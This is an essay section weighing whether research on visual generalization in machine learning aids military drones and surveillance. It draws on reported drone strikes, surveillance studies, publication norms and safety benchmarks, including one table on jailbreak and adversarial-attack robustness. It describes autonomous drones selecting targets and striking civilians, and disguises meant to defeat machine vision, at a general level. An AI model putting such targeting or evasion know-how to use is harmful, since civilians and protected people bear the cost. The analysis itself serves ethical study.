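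There is good evidence that failures of machine vision currently hinder armies. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition works well in controlled settings but less well in war. Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken both ordinary and infrared cameras, and in combat the software recognises targets at about half the distance, on average, that it does in the best conditions. CSIS lists harsh weather and camouflaged or fast-moving targets among the reasons Ukraine has introduced autonomy in small steps. Garcia and Katirai argue that for decades computer vision performed too poorly for reliable commercial use, let alone war, and that the harms of military AI stayed largely theoretical until the technology improved.

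Research on visual generalization would not overcome all of these obstacles. Camouflage is designed to prevent detection, so handling it is a problem of adversarial robustness. Thick fog can hide a vehicle from a camera completely, and training cannot recover information that the image does not contain. A different sensor might help, or the attacker could wait for the fog to clear.

Military developers deal with visual shift by training small models on small datasets and replacing them often, which is the strongest evidence against the premise. The Ukrainian ministry's team found that models trained for footage from a particular kind of drone or satellite were much more accurate than one model for everything. Small models also run on cheap chips and take little time to retrain. Training data from the place of use reduces the shift that a model has to handle, as with the local demonstrations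 in the trial by Nguyen and colleagues.

Scaleout also expects snow, camouflage and new kinds of target to degrade a fixed detector, because the detector reflects the conditions of its training. It therefore lets each military unit retrain the detector on its own images and share the changes to the model, while the images stay with the unit. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout has partnered with the company AI Verse to add computer-generated training data. Peter Sarlin, a co-founder of Silo AI who now develops AI for drones, told Sifted that model development never ends.

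Retraining only partly substitutes for better generalization. When the first snow of winter falls, no one has images from that winter yet, so soldiers have to use the old model until it is retrained. A model that generalizes better would lose less accuracy in the meantime and might need fewer new examples afterwards. Compared with retraining alone, it would save time and labelling and miss fewer targets, but this advantage could be modest for an army with a steady supply of footage.

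Premise 4 is therefore well supported for general vision tools and national armies, but much less so for the methods in papers such as KAGE-Bench, which were built for a different kind of system and have a cheap alternative.

### The Swedish test of January 2026

A drone tested in Sweden chose its own target, going further than the guidance software in the CSIS figures. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), drawing on a TechRadar report, describes the small drone flying over a snow-covered test range. Scaleout's software detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and flew the drone to it. The drone then dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits and launched the drone, and a standby pilot did not intervene.

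Reports differ on how independent the drone was. According to the headline of Downing's *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026), it worked with "zero external comms", while InternetUA says that the pilot had a continuous link. Both can be true if the link was a precaution and the software didn't use it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. Within those limits, the drone acted as an autonomous weapon system.

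Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* presents the company's work as part of Winter Demo 2026, an event held by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. Scaleout's longer account, published in February, has more detail on vision. It describes a trial at the same place but names a different drone and different target vehicles, so it may concern another flight. Heavy fog and low-contrast snow made detection difficult, and the detector sometimes lost its target. The drone then flew towards the place where it had last detected the vehicle and kept searching. In effect, the system could tolerate some visual failure, which is another way to manage without better visual generalization.

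One successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. The organisers chose the site and the vehicles, and there were no civilians on the range for the software to mistake for targets. Pixel Magazine describes a Scaleout demonstration in which the screen showed a military vehicle identified with 89% probability, and a shot followed automatically. That figure is the model's own estimate, and even if such estimates were accurate on average, 11 of every 100 identifications at that level would be wrong. In unfamiliar conditions, a network's confidence can also stay high while its accuracy falls.

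Other armed forces are testing similar abilities. Soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States flew drone swarms in England that autonomously picked out targets in woodland, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). In a US test described by Defense and Munitions, one soldier assigned three targets and authorised the use of force, and software handled the navigation and final approach. The software in the two tests may well need similar vision, but the tests differ in how much the soldiers decided.

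Weapons that select their own targets are older than the research on visual generalization. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch by following their signals, then attacks them. Vision extends this kind of autonomy to targets that emit no signal, including people on foot and vehicles that look much like civilian ones.

### Russian research on guidance

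In November 2026 the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian investigative group, and the technology site AIN published a study of Russian autonomous weapons. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* describes a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology who spoke in 2022 about cameras for drones, real-time image processing and navigation without GPS. The researcher was later named on patents for recognising military equipment automatically, finding objects by their image and guiding aircraft. The study also reports that a co-founder of a Russian drone maker told the defence ministry in 2023 about talks with an AI team over a guidance system.

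The evidence connecting this researcher to weapons is the patents. Nationality or a post at a Russian institute would not be evidence of a connection, and the study doesn't support any conclusion about other scientists there. A patent describes an invention but doesn't show that anyone built it or that it works in combat. Molfar is based in a country under attack by the weapons it studies, so it has reason both to investigate closely and to stress the danger.

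In this case, the expertise seems to have moved with a person, who could apply it whether or not anyone had published the code. The warnings in research papers describe a different risk, in which a stranger picks up a published method.

AIN also points out that visual guidance is old. In the 1980s, US Tomahawk cruise missiles corrected their course by comparing images of the ground with stored pictures. The equipment is now cheaper and smaller, and a computer the size of a credit card can do this work. Much of this change comes from cheap commercial electronics. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identifies 705 components relevant to AI in Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from companies headquartered in the United States. It also finds that Russian developers adapt foreign models whose weights anyone can download. Its examples,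 such as Llama and Qwen, are best known as language models, so they are stronger evidence for the reuse of open models in general than for the reuse of robust vision.

The Molfar study argues that even if the algorithms have an error rate of 25%, the number of weapons cancels out the disadvantage. By the 1/*p* calculation, a success rate of 75% does mean only 1.33 attempts per hit, but an error can also harm civilians. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and 25 attack the wrong thing. A commander who doesn't care about civilians has only lost 25 drones, while one who means to obey the law has to ask what those drones hit and may have to stop using the weapon until it improves. The CSIS study of Russia reports that the country has continued to use its V2U drone, which is probably fully autonomous, despite the civilian casualties it has caused.

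Better visual generalization can thus help a lawful user more than an unlawful one, because only the lawful user was waiting for it to improve before using the system. This weakens premise 4 for indiscriminate attacks, which need little accuracy, but not for attacks on particular people, such as members of one ethnic group or a single journalist. In those attacks, the attacker needs to recognise the victim and may fail in poor light.

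### Armed groups and criminals

The evidence so far concerns states and does not easily apply to smaller groups. Righetti and Boulanin warn that open robotics lowers barriers for non-state actors. The barriers it lowers depend on what each group lacks.

Small groups often lack trained pilots, and autonomous software could replace a skill that takes many hours of flying to acquire. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. But the main reason for autonomy in Ukraine is jamming, and a criminal in an ordinary city would seldom face a military jammer. With a working radio link, a human pilot can steer by video, and a robust detector would add less because human vision already generalizes well across light and weather.

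Data may matter more. An army can retrain its models every few weeks because it has fresh footage and people to label it. A small group has neither, and would depend on a model that worked in new surroundings without retraining. Research on visual generalization tries to provide such a model, so it could matter more to small groups than to armies. A group could also try to capture or buy a finished module, but unlike an open model, it might be locked. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software, and one widely used guidance system needs a code before each mission.

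This reasoning shows which users would gain most, but not that any of them have gained. The histories of Skydio and Scaleout suggest that the later stages of the route took companies years of work with armed forces. A group that wanted only a crude result could skip much of that work, but it might not need robust vision at all.

### Surveillance

A surveillance system does not need a control policy, since it can send an alert to a person. It still has to recognise the same face or car at noon and under a street lamp, so it benefits from robustness to changes in appearance. It is also easier to deploy than a drone, because it needs no aircraft and many cameras are already in place.

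Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues measured the connection between research and surveillance in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025). They studied more than 19,000 papers from one leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025). The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The researchers also found language that could hide this use of human data, such as papers that refer to people as "objects".

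Patent citations link specific papers to later inventions across a whole field, which the history of a single company cannot do. But the link is loose, because an inventor may cite a paper as background without using its method, and many patents never become products. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and the field grew enormously over the same decades, so the share of research that contributes to surveillance may have risen much less. The sample of 100 is also small, but with a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, the 90% figure would still indicate a large majority.

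The definition matters more, because the study counts the analysis of human spaces, such as homes and streets, as well as the detection of faces and bodies. A driverless car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, and so extracts data about people. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower definition. It considers only algorithms, such as facial recognition, that someone could use to surveil individuals or groups, and notes that many of their applications are benign, including tagging friends in photographs. Under either definition, the figures describe what the research makes possible but don't show how much of the resulting surveillance is wrongful.

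Garcia and Katirai studied conference sponsorship instead of citations. They listed 469 technology companies and research institutes that had sponsored three major computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, then searched the sponsors' websites, the wider web and existing databases for ties to military or surveillance work. They found such ties for 44% of the sponsors, or about 206, and roughly 30% of those did not disclose them publicly. The result shows that many potential users are close to the field and know its work, but not what they took from it. For example, a large company may sponsor a conference to recruit engineers for a photo app while another division sells cameras to the police.

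None of these counts isolates visual generalization. A paper that makes face recognition work in dim light and one that makes it run faster would count equally, so the figures don't measure how much robustness research has added to surveillance. They make it plausible that someone would buy a robust method for recognising people, but they are weaker evidence of demand for a method for ignoring a purple background in a game.

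Adopting robust methods changes who is harmed as well as how much. A system that misidentifies people in poor light can send police to the wrong home, and better visual generalization would spare some of those people. A government that uses the same system to find peaceful protesters harms the people it identifies correctly, and better generalization could help it find them at night and in the rain too.

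## Whether visual fragility protects people

If a government's cameras recognise protesters less often at night, that weakness gives the protesters some protection. The same is true of a family that crosses open ground in fog because drones detect people less reliably in it. People escape machines used against them partly by changing how things look, or by waiting for the light or weather to change. Research on visual generalization makes machines fail less often when things look different, so it may weaken this defence.

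The argument also assumes that robustness to ordinary changes in appearance helps machines cope with deliberate changes, or at least with the poor visibility that people exploit. It further assumes that visual failures prevent more harm than they cause, even though a machine that sees badly can also hit the wrong person.

### People who resist recognition

Security researchers usually use "attacker" to mean anyone who tries to make a machine-learning system fail. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) objects that the attacker may be a peaceful protester. A face-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so any improvement that defeats one disguise defeats the other. The paper also criticises a US military research programme for aiming to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived" without specifying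 who might be deceiving it.

They illustrate the problem with an imagined contest between a surveillance state and dissidents. The dissidents cover their faces, and the state adopts software that can recognise partly hidden faces. The dissidents then wear clothing with patterns that confuse the software, and the state hardens it against those patterns. When the dissidents find another disguise, the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

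The story is invented, but each technique in it comes from published research. The state's first countermeasure is close to visual generalization, since software that can recognize hidden faces is just as useful for unlocking a phone when its owner is wearing a scarf. The last step complicates the case for fragility, because the weakness of face recognition protected the dissidents for a while but then gave the state a reason to adopt more invasive surveillance.

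Only part of the paper concerns appearance. Two of its three examples of socially useful attacks involve probing a model to learn whose data it contains or how it makes decisions, such as decisions about credit. Albert and colleagues want vendors to refuse to harden systems for clients who would use them against people exercising their rights, so the decision depends on the client's purpose. They don't conclude that developers should leave every system fragile.

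### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known attempt to exploit visual fragility in war was meant to protect aircraft. A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base, and later pictures show them on other types of aircraft. Russia clearly put the tyres there, but its reason is less certain.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents this reason for the tyres as confirmed by the US military, based on a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. The event transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, supports a narrower claim. Moore called tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes many computer-vision models fail to recognise the plane,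 but the passage does not mention Russia or anyone's motives.

Russia probably put tyres on its aircraft to confuse machine vision, though this is unconfirmed. According to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, Russia has never explained the tyres, and some observers thought they might physically shield the aircraft against drones. The visual explanation is more likely because Ukraine had recently acquired missiles that find their targets with infrared images, as The War Zone points out, and because Russia also painted the outlines of aircraft on the tarmac, which could not stop an explosion. Justin Bronk, an airpower expert quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024), thought the outlines were probably meant to lure drones that use simple image recognition away from real aircraft.

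Whether the tyres on Russian bombers protected them is unknown. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones in Operation Spiderweb, and hit bombers that had little protection beyond the tyres, according to The Insider. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine had trained AI on old Russian aircraft in museums so that the drones would strike weak spots, but adds that the full details were not yet known. If human pilots steered some of the drones by video, the tyres would have made little difference to those drones. The operation doesn't show how the tyres would have fared against an image-matching missile.

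The case is still relevant because visual fragility protects anyone who can exploit it, including the crews of bombers that launch missiles at Ukrainian cities, and because the protection can be brief. Moore suggested that soldiers could label pictures of the disguised planes and retrain the model, but warned that the enemy could then cover the planes with something else. If retraining takes six months, each new disguise works for up to six months. If it takes a week, an air force has to change its disguises weekly to stay ahead. An air force might manage that, but a farmer who needs to drive the same tractor every day could not.

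### Ordinary changes and deliberate ones

One objection to the whole argument is that visual generalization differs from adversarial robustness. A policy can learn to handle dusk and snow and still fail on an image designed to defeat it. Zelezetsky and colleagues exclude such images from their claims about Latent Space Perturbation.

That exclusion is narrower than it seems. People can deliberately avoid recognition with a scarf, a tarpaulin or a walk after dark, without designing anything around a network's internal values. A protester's scarf affects the machine in the same way as a scarf worn against the cold, because the effect depends on how unusual the resulting image is, regardless of the wearer's intention.

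A simple model shows who would lose protection. Let *D* be the set of appearances that a person can adopt, and *p*(*d*) the probability that a system recognises the person with appearance *d*. Someone who knows these probabilities and wants to hide will choose the appearance with the lowest one, so the chance of recognition is

min *p*(*d*), for *d* in *D*.

Suppose the system recognises a bare face 90% of the time, a face behind a scarf 30% of the time, and someone wearing a specially designed pattern 20% of the time. If better visual generalization raises the figure for the scarf to 80% and leaves the pattern at 20%, people who can obtain the pattern are as safe as before, but people who have only a scarf are much more likely to be recognised.

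In this example, when a system becomes robust to natural shifts, people without technical help lose protection, while well-equipped groups, including armies and organised criminals, keep it. People who never tried to hide, such as someone walking past a camera in heavy rain, also lose protection.

The size of this effect is an empirical question. Latent Space Perturbation still had an advantage, though a smaller one, when Zelezetsky and colleagues inverted all the colours, so robustness can extend somewhat beyond the shifts a method was built for. But they tested games and simulated robot arms, not people trying to hide. The objection refutes the claim that all research on visual generalization undermines all disguises, but it doesn't show that the simplest disguises, which most people would use, would still work.

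### The V2U and its casualties

The other main objection is that fragile weapons endanger the people whom fragility is supposed to protect. Russia's V2U drone, which CSIS judges to be probably fully autonomous and still in use despite civilian casualties, does not prove this. The full case study does not state that the drone killed or injured civilians because it mistook them for soldiers.

The V2U drone reportedly carries up to three kilograms of explosive and can search for and select targets with an onboard computer. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for a mobile-phone network, which could have linked them to an operator. Those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system, which is part of the evidence that they were fully autonomous. The drones' software is said to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast,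 shape and motion.

The study describes only one incident involving civilians in detail, from May 2025. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) traces what appears to be the same incident to a post by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist known as Flash. The post described drones diving towards cars and people in the market of Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Neither account gives casualty figures or explains why the drones attacked that target.

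At least three explanations fit. The drones may have mistaken civilian cars for military ones, in which case better vision might have prevented the attack. The developers may instead have trained them to attack any cluster of vehicles. If so, the drones recognised their target correctly, and better vision would only have helped them find other markets to attack. Or a person may have been involved, since the incident took place before V2Us without modems were intercepted, and Ukrainian military intelligence believed that an operator could fly the V2U by hand. Seven drones circling together makes autonomy more likely than manual control, but it doesn't show what the developers had set the software to look for, which Calibre Defence also regards as unclear.

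Visual generalization can help a drone recognise a car in fog as reliably as in sunlight, but whether the car is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what, which the image may not show. Both armies use civilian vehicles near the front, so a soldier's car may look exactly like a farmer's. Calibre Defence considers such cars very difficult to target correctly unless the drone's camera shows uniformed soldiers getting in.

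### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A later attack is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and choose its exact target itself. Ukrainian officials said they could read the unencrypted data on its computer and that the software had learned to recognise objects such as propane tanks. They inferred the drone was probably heading for the tanks.

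Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. That seems to conflict with the CSIS account of the V2U, but "casualties" includes the wounded, and the earlier reports may not meet the same standard of documentation. Most of the evidence about Zaporizhzhia comes from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Nvidia, which makes the drone's computer, independently confirmed the computer's model from photographs, but that doesn't establish how the drone chose its target.

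The Insider reports that the drone exploded because it failed to get around a building near the station. Fragility did not protect the three people who died there. Yet a drone that had seen the building in time might have hit the propane tanks and killed other people at the station. The failure may also have been one of steering, in which case better vision would not have helped. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming such drones at petrol station pumps and tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. If they are right, improving the drone's vision would have made an attack on a civilian site more likely to succeed.

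### Whether better recognition spares civilians

Supporters of AI in weapons argue that it can reduce civilian harm. An artillery shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. Some experts cited by Kramer argue that a weapon that can examine its target before striking is safer even if it sometimes makes mistakes, so armies should eventually have to use such weapons. On this view, visual fragility is a defect that kills people, and researchers who remove it help protect civilians. Opponents, including the Red Cross and human rights groups, reply that a machine without human supervision may fail to distinguish civilians from combatants.

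Small drones flown by people offer a test of one part of this dispute, because a human pilot watching live video can recognise a bicycle or a bus in most kinds of light, roughly as researchers hope robust machine vision will. *Deadly drones* (2025), a bulletin by UN human rights monitors in Ukraine, says that live video should in principle help operators verify their targets. But it documents attacks on civilians who showed no sign of taking part in hostilities, including people on bicycles. Most of the casualties it records resulted from Russian attacks in territory under Ukrainian control.

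Human Rights Watch examined videos of drone attacks in the city of Kherson and concluded that the operators knew what they were hitting. This indicates that they could see well enough to spare the victims and attacked them deliberately. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry classified large-scale Russian drone strikes in the area as crimes against humanity, according to Kyiv Post's *Civilians, Rescuers Hunted*.

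These cases show that accurate recognition is not sufficient to protect civilians. We cannot tell from them how often good vision saves lives, or how much it helps when the user wants to protect civilians, because investigators can collect videos of attacks, but an operator who recognises a family and turns away seldom leaves a record.

### Careful and careless users

Two hypothetical users, each launching 100 drones, illustrate the effect of better vision. A careful user aims only at military targets. A careless user attacks any vehicle, in an area where half the vehicles are civilian. With a fragile system, 50 of each user's drones hit what the user wanted to hit, 10 hit civilians by mistake, and 40 hit nothing. With a robust system, the figures are 80, 2 and 18.

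| User and system | Hits on military targets | Civilian targets the user accepted | Civilians hit by mistake | All civilian hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, fragile | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Careful, robust | 80 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Careless, fragile | 25 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Careless, robust | 40 | 40 | 2 | 42 |

Better vision prevents eight civilian hits by the careful user and adds seven by the careless one. Both make fewer mistakes, but the careless user also becomes better at hitting civilians who were never a mistake. The number of civilian hits is

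*H* = *N*(*kh* + *m*),

where *N* is the number of launches, *k* the share of the user's chosen targets that are civilian, *h* the chance of hitting a chosen target, and *m* the chance of hitting a civilian by mistake. In the example, better vision raises *h* by 0.30 and lowers *m* by 0.08. With the same number of launches, civilian hits fall only if 0.30*k* is less than 0.08, or if *k* is below about 27%.

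A user can exceed that limit without malice. If soldiers often travel in ordinary cars, an army that means to attack only soldiers may misjudge who is inside, and seeing the cars more clearly would not help it tell. If 30% of its chosen targets are civilian, the robust system would cause 26 civilian hits per 100 launches, compared with 25 for the fragile one.

The number of launches may also change. With robust drones, the careful user hits a fifth as many civilians per launch, so total civilian hits rise if launches grow more than fivefold. That could happen because a careful army may have kept a fragile weapon in storage or used it only far from towns. But if the new strikes replace shelling, civilians may still be better off. Suppose the robust drones destroy 80 military targets and hit two civilians. If destroying the same targets with shells would have hit 20 civilians, using the drones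 spares 18.

A careless user has less reason to wait for better vision, and according to the Molfar study, low prices and mass production also make it possible to do without human control. Visual fragility therefore restrains armies most when they care about avoiding mistakes. It protects people from other armies only by making individual attacks fail, as in the 40 of 100 launches that hit nothing.

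Even a careless user could sometimes do less harm with better vision. Beskrestnov told the Odessa Journal that Russian operators attack civilian vehicles when they find no military target, because the drone cannot return. If operators behave this way and find a military target on 40 flights out of 100, up to 60 flights end in attacks on civilians. A system that found military targets on 60 flights would reduce that maximum to 40. This benefit requires military targets within range. On a city street with none, better vision makes the drone more likely to hit a civilian vehicle.

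## Whether robustness researchers should weigh misuse

Premise 5 is that researchers should weigh the consequences of their work on visual generalization. Each of the main arguments about this premise depends on a factual claim, for example about who uses the research, how soon someone else would have produced it, or which accidents it prevents.

### What a researcher can foresee

People who can see that their work may contribute to serious harm have some reason to consider that, even if someone else would do the harm. A locksmith who teaches lock-opening, for example, has reason to think about who has enrolled. The usual reply is that people can foresee almost any harm in general terms. Better batteries and cheaper cameras also help people who attack others with drones, and a duty that covered every such improvement would be too broad to guide anyone. Anyone making the argument therefore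 needs a way to tell which cases call for thought.

The 2026 checklist that authors submit with their papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks them to point out any "direct path" to negative applications. For example, it says that authors who improve the quality of image generators can reasonably mention deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. Authors who present a generic algorithm for training neural networks need not, although their algorithm would also help people train deepfake models faster.

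A better image generator improves the quality that makes a deepfake convincing, while a better training algorithm improves all networks alike. This seems to be what separates the examples, rather than the number of harmless uses, since image generators have many of those too. By that test, a method that keeps an object detector accurate in fog belongs with the image generator, because armed drones use such detectors and fog is one of the conditions that limit them. Latent Space Perturbation, which has no obvious place in drone software like Scaleout's, is closer to the training algorithm, and KAGE-Bench is further still from any weapon. Research on visual generalization therefore includes both kinds of work, and authors have to judge each paper separately.

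The word "direct" matters because ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for computational linguistics conferences, encourages authors to discuss risks if they see "a path" to an application, direct or not. Under that wording, a paper on Latent Space Perturbation would probably also need a sentence on misuse. The 2022 NeurIPS guidelines added that being foundational "does not imply that research has no societal impacts", but the 2026 checklist omits this clause. Some authors rely on the narrower NeurIPS standard. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026), on models that divide images into regions, leaves out a discussion of impacts because they are indirect and depend on later deployments, and *ModHiFi* (2025) does so because the research is foundational.

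The conference's Code of Ethics is broader than its checklist. In the code, NeurIPS (2026) tells contributors to consider "foreseeable situations" in which people could use their technology to injure or kill, including through side effects and misuse, and makes no exception for generic methods. It also says researchers should recommend or build protections if applications could cause serious accidents. The conference refuses papers whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, but that rule would exclude very little work on visual generalization.

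So NeurIPS already applies a weak form of premise 5. Authors must consider a wide range of consequences, but they need to report only the direct ones. The conference enforces the reporting lightly, since answering "No" is generally not a reason to reject a paper. In its guidelines for evaluations and datasets, it also tells reviewers of benchmark papers to reward authors who are open about possible harm. The conference could be wrong about ethics, but its rule makes it harder to object that weighing misuse is an eccentric demand from outside the field.

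### If others would publish anyway

A researcher might accept all this but still argue that one paper changes almost nothing, because the literature is large, each improvement is small, and another team would soon publish the same idea.

Even a small improvement in robustness can add to the expected amount of misuse. Suppose 50 papers each raise a system's success rate by one percentage point, taking it from 40% to 90%. A buyer will adopt the system once its success rate passes a threshold somewhere in that range, but nobody knows where. If every point is equally likely, each paper has a 2% chance of triggering adoption. If adoption leads to 500 wrongful uses, each paper's expected contribution is ten wrongful uses. Most of the papers will turn out to have made no difference, but their authors couldn't have known that beforehand.

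Replaceability, or whether someone else would publish the same work anyway, is a separate matter. Suppose five teams have independently found a method that will lead to 20 wrongful uses once any of them publishes it. If any one team stays silent, the other four will publish. Each team can truthfully say that its own marginal contribution is zero, yet publication still causes 20 wrongful uses. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore want each researcher to set replaceability aside and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

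They take the same view of the claim that a paper is only an incremental addition to existing work. This directly answers the reasoning in STARWM, which found no harm specific to itself.

No researcher can decide for a whole field. A team that withholds a paper while its rivals publish loses the credit without preventing misuse. Asking what the whole field should do is therefore more useful for setting a conference's or funder's rules than for guiding one doctoral student. The answer doesn't necessarily favour restraint either, because if every researcher stopped working on visual generalization, self-driving cars would continue to fail in fog.

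Those who argue that others would publish anyway also tend to miss that this reduces a paper's benefits by the same proportion as its harms. Suppose a method would lead to 40 wrongful uses and prevent 200 accidents a year, and another team would publish it three months later. The first team's paper then brings forward 10 wrongful uses and the prevention of 50 accidents. Both numbers are a quarter of the annual figures, so the ratio of harm to benefit is unchanged. Replaceability makes the decision to publish less important, but it cannot make a harmful paper harmless, and researchers who use it to dismiss the risks should discount their claimed benefits equally.

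A team's marginal contribution to misuse may depend more on what it releases than on whether it publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. They use the term "Goldilocks zone" to describe the people who gain most from a publication, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

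Which groups could misuse robustness research depends on the form in which it is released. A small armed group may be unable to turn a paper's idea into a working system, but it could use a finished model that recognises people in any weather. Withholding the model could therefore prevent some misuse even if the idea were published. Shevlane and Dafoe add that publishing an idea alone often leads others to build the practical tools later, so the protection may be temporary.

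### Attackers, defenders and robots

Publishing can also help people protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether it helps them more than it helps attackers. The answer depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. It also depends on how many people would start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it could spread.

The researchers' clearest case for openness is a software flaw. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, and once it is public, programmers can often fix it within weeks and distribute the fix automatically over the internet. But the researchers warn against assuming that AI is similar, and they give drones as one counterexample. When they wrote, there was no cheap, effective remedy for drone attacks on airports and oil facilities, partly because a drone can approach many different points along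 many routes.

Research on visual generalization gives defenders even less to repair. A paper that shows how to recognise vehicles in unfamiliar light reveals no flaw that the vehicles' owners could fix. Defenders could use the same method in cameras that detect drones, since those cameras also have to work in fog. But they would have to buy and install the cameras at every site worth protecting, while an attacker needs to equip only the drones it launches. In Ukraine, the existing defence was to jam the drones' radio links, and onboard vision has made jamming less effective.

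A benchmark result showing that a change of colour defeats a detector helps both people who want to avoid detection and engineers who want to correct the weakness. As with the tyres on Russian bombers, which group gains more depends on how quickly the engineers can retrain the detector. A new training method, by contrast, mainly helps whoever operates the machine.

The framework also fits robots poorly because it requires a clear division between attackers and defenders. In a war, the same drone can defend an invaded country and later hit civilians. A government that uses face recognition against peaceful protesters may call itself the defender. The framework doesn't specify which uses are wrongful, so researchers have to decide that before they can work out whom publication helps.

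It also leaves out most of the reasons for building robots. Shevlane and Dafoe limit their main analysis to intentional harm, set aside benefits unrelated to security, and say that the result should be only one input to a decision about publishing. In the earlier example, suppose the method that leads to 40 wrongful uses a year also helps defenders stop 15 attacks. If we count only security effects, publication causes a net 25 harmful events. But if the 200 accidents it prevents are comparably serious, publication is clearly beneficial overall.

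Adding up harms in this way leaves out who suffers them. Better vision may protect passengers in Phoenix while helping a drone find people in the fog near a front line. Someone who believes that benefits to one group cannot simply cancel serious wrongs to another will not accept the sum. This disagreement is about justice, and better forecasts of misuse would not resolve it.

### Safety work or capability work

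Some researchers could object that robustness is itself safety research, and that they shouldn't have to worry about wrongdoers who also benefit from it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) supports this classification, listing robustness first among four problems for the field. It points to rare scenes that still defeat autonomous vehicles, such as a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, or one printed on a shirt, which a car should ignore. An error in either case can kill someone.

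They also argue that companies have an incentive to make systems partly robust, but too little incentive to prepare them for extreme events outside past experience. For example, a company that sells warehouse robots will pay to make them work under different lighting, because customers would notice if they failed, but it may not pay for protection against an event that happens once in ten years. Research on visual generalization to such rare events is therefore more likely to be safety work that the market would not otherwise supply.

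A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, still listed robustness as a safety area. But they worried that work on safety can also make a model more capable in general, a side effect they called a *capabilities externality*, which may help or harm safety. They recommended that researchers measure both the safety gain and the effect on general performance, such as accuracy in classifying ordinary images, and aim to improve the balance between the two.

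In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They measured the capability of language models by combining scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, and that of vision models by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their safety rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They regarded anything below 40% as low.

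| Robustness benchmark | What makes it difficult | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (vision) | Unaltered photographs that vision models find hard to classify | 97.9% |
| Gradient attacks on ImageNet (vision) | Small pixel changes calculated to cause errors | −41.8% |
| ANLI (language) | Questions that people wrote to fool language models | 81.5% |
| GCG (language) | Text calculated to make a chatbot produce harmful content | −28.4% |

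Visual generalization resembles the first row more than the second, because nobody designs its difficulties to defeat the model. The result suggests that robustness to natural images comes largely from having a better vision model. By the standard of Ren and colleagues, work on this kind of robustness would not count as distinct progress in safety.

The two vision results are less comparable than they look, because Ren and colleagues obtained the first from 63 standard models and the second from a separate set trained to resist attacks. Many models in the second set were copies of the same network, trained against attacks of different strengths. Such training often reduces ordinary accuracy, which could explain much of the negative correlation. The contrast between natural and calculated difficulties is probably real, but its size depends on which models one compares.

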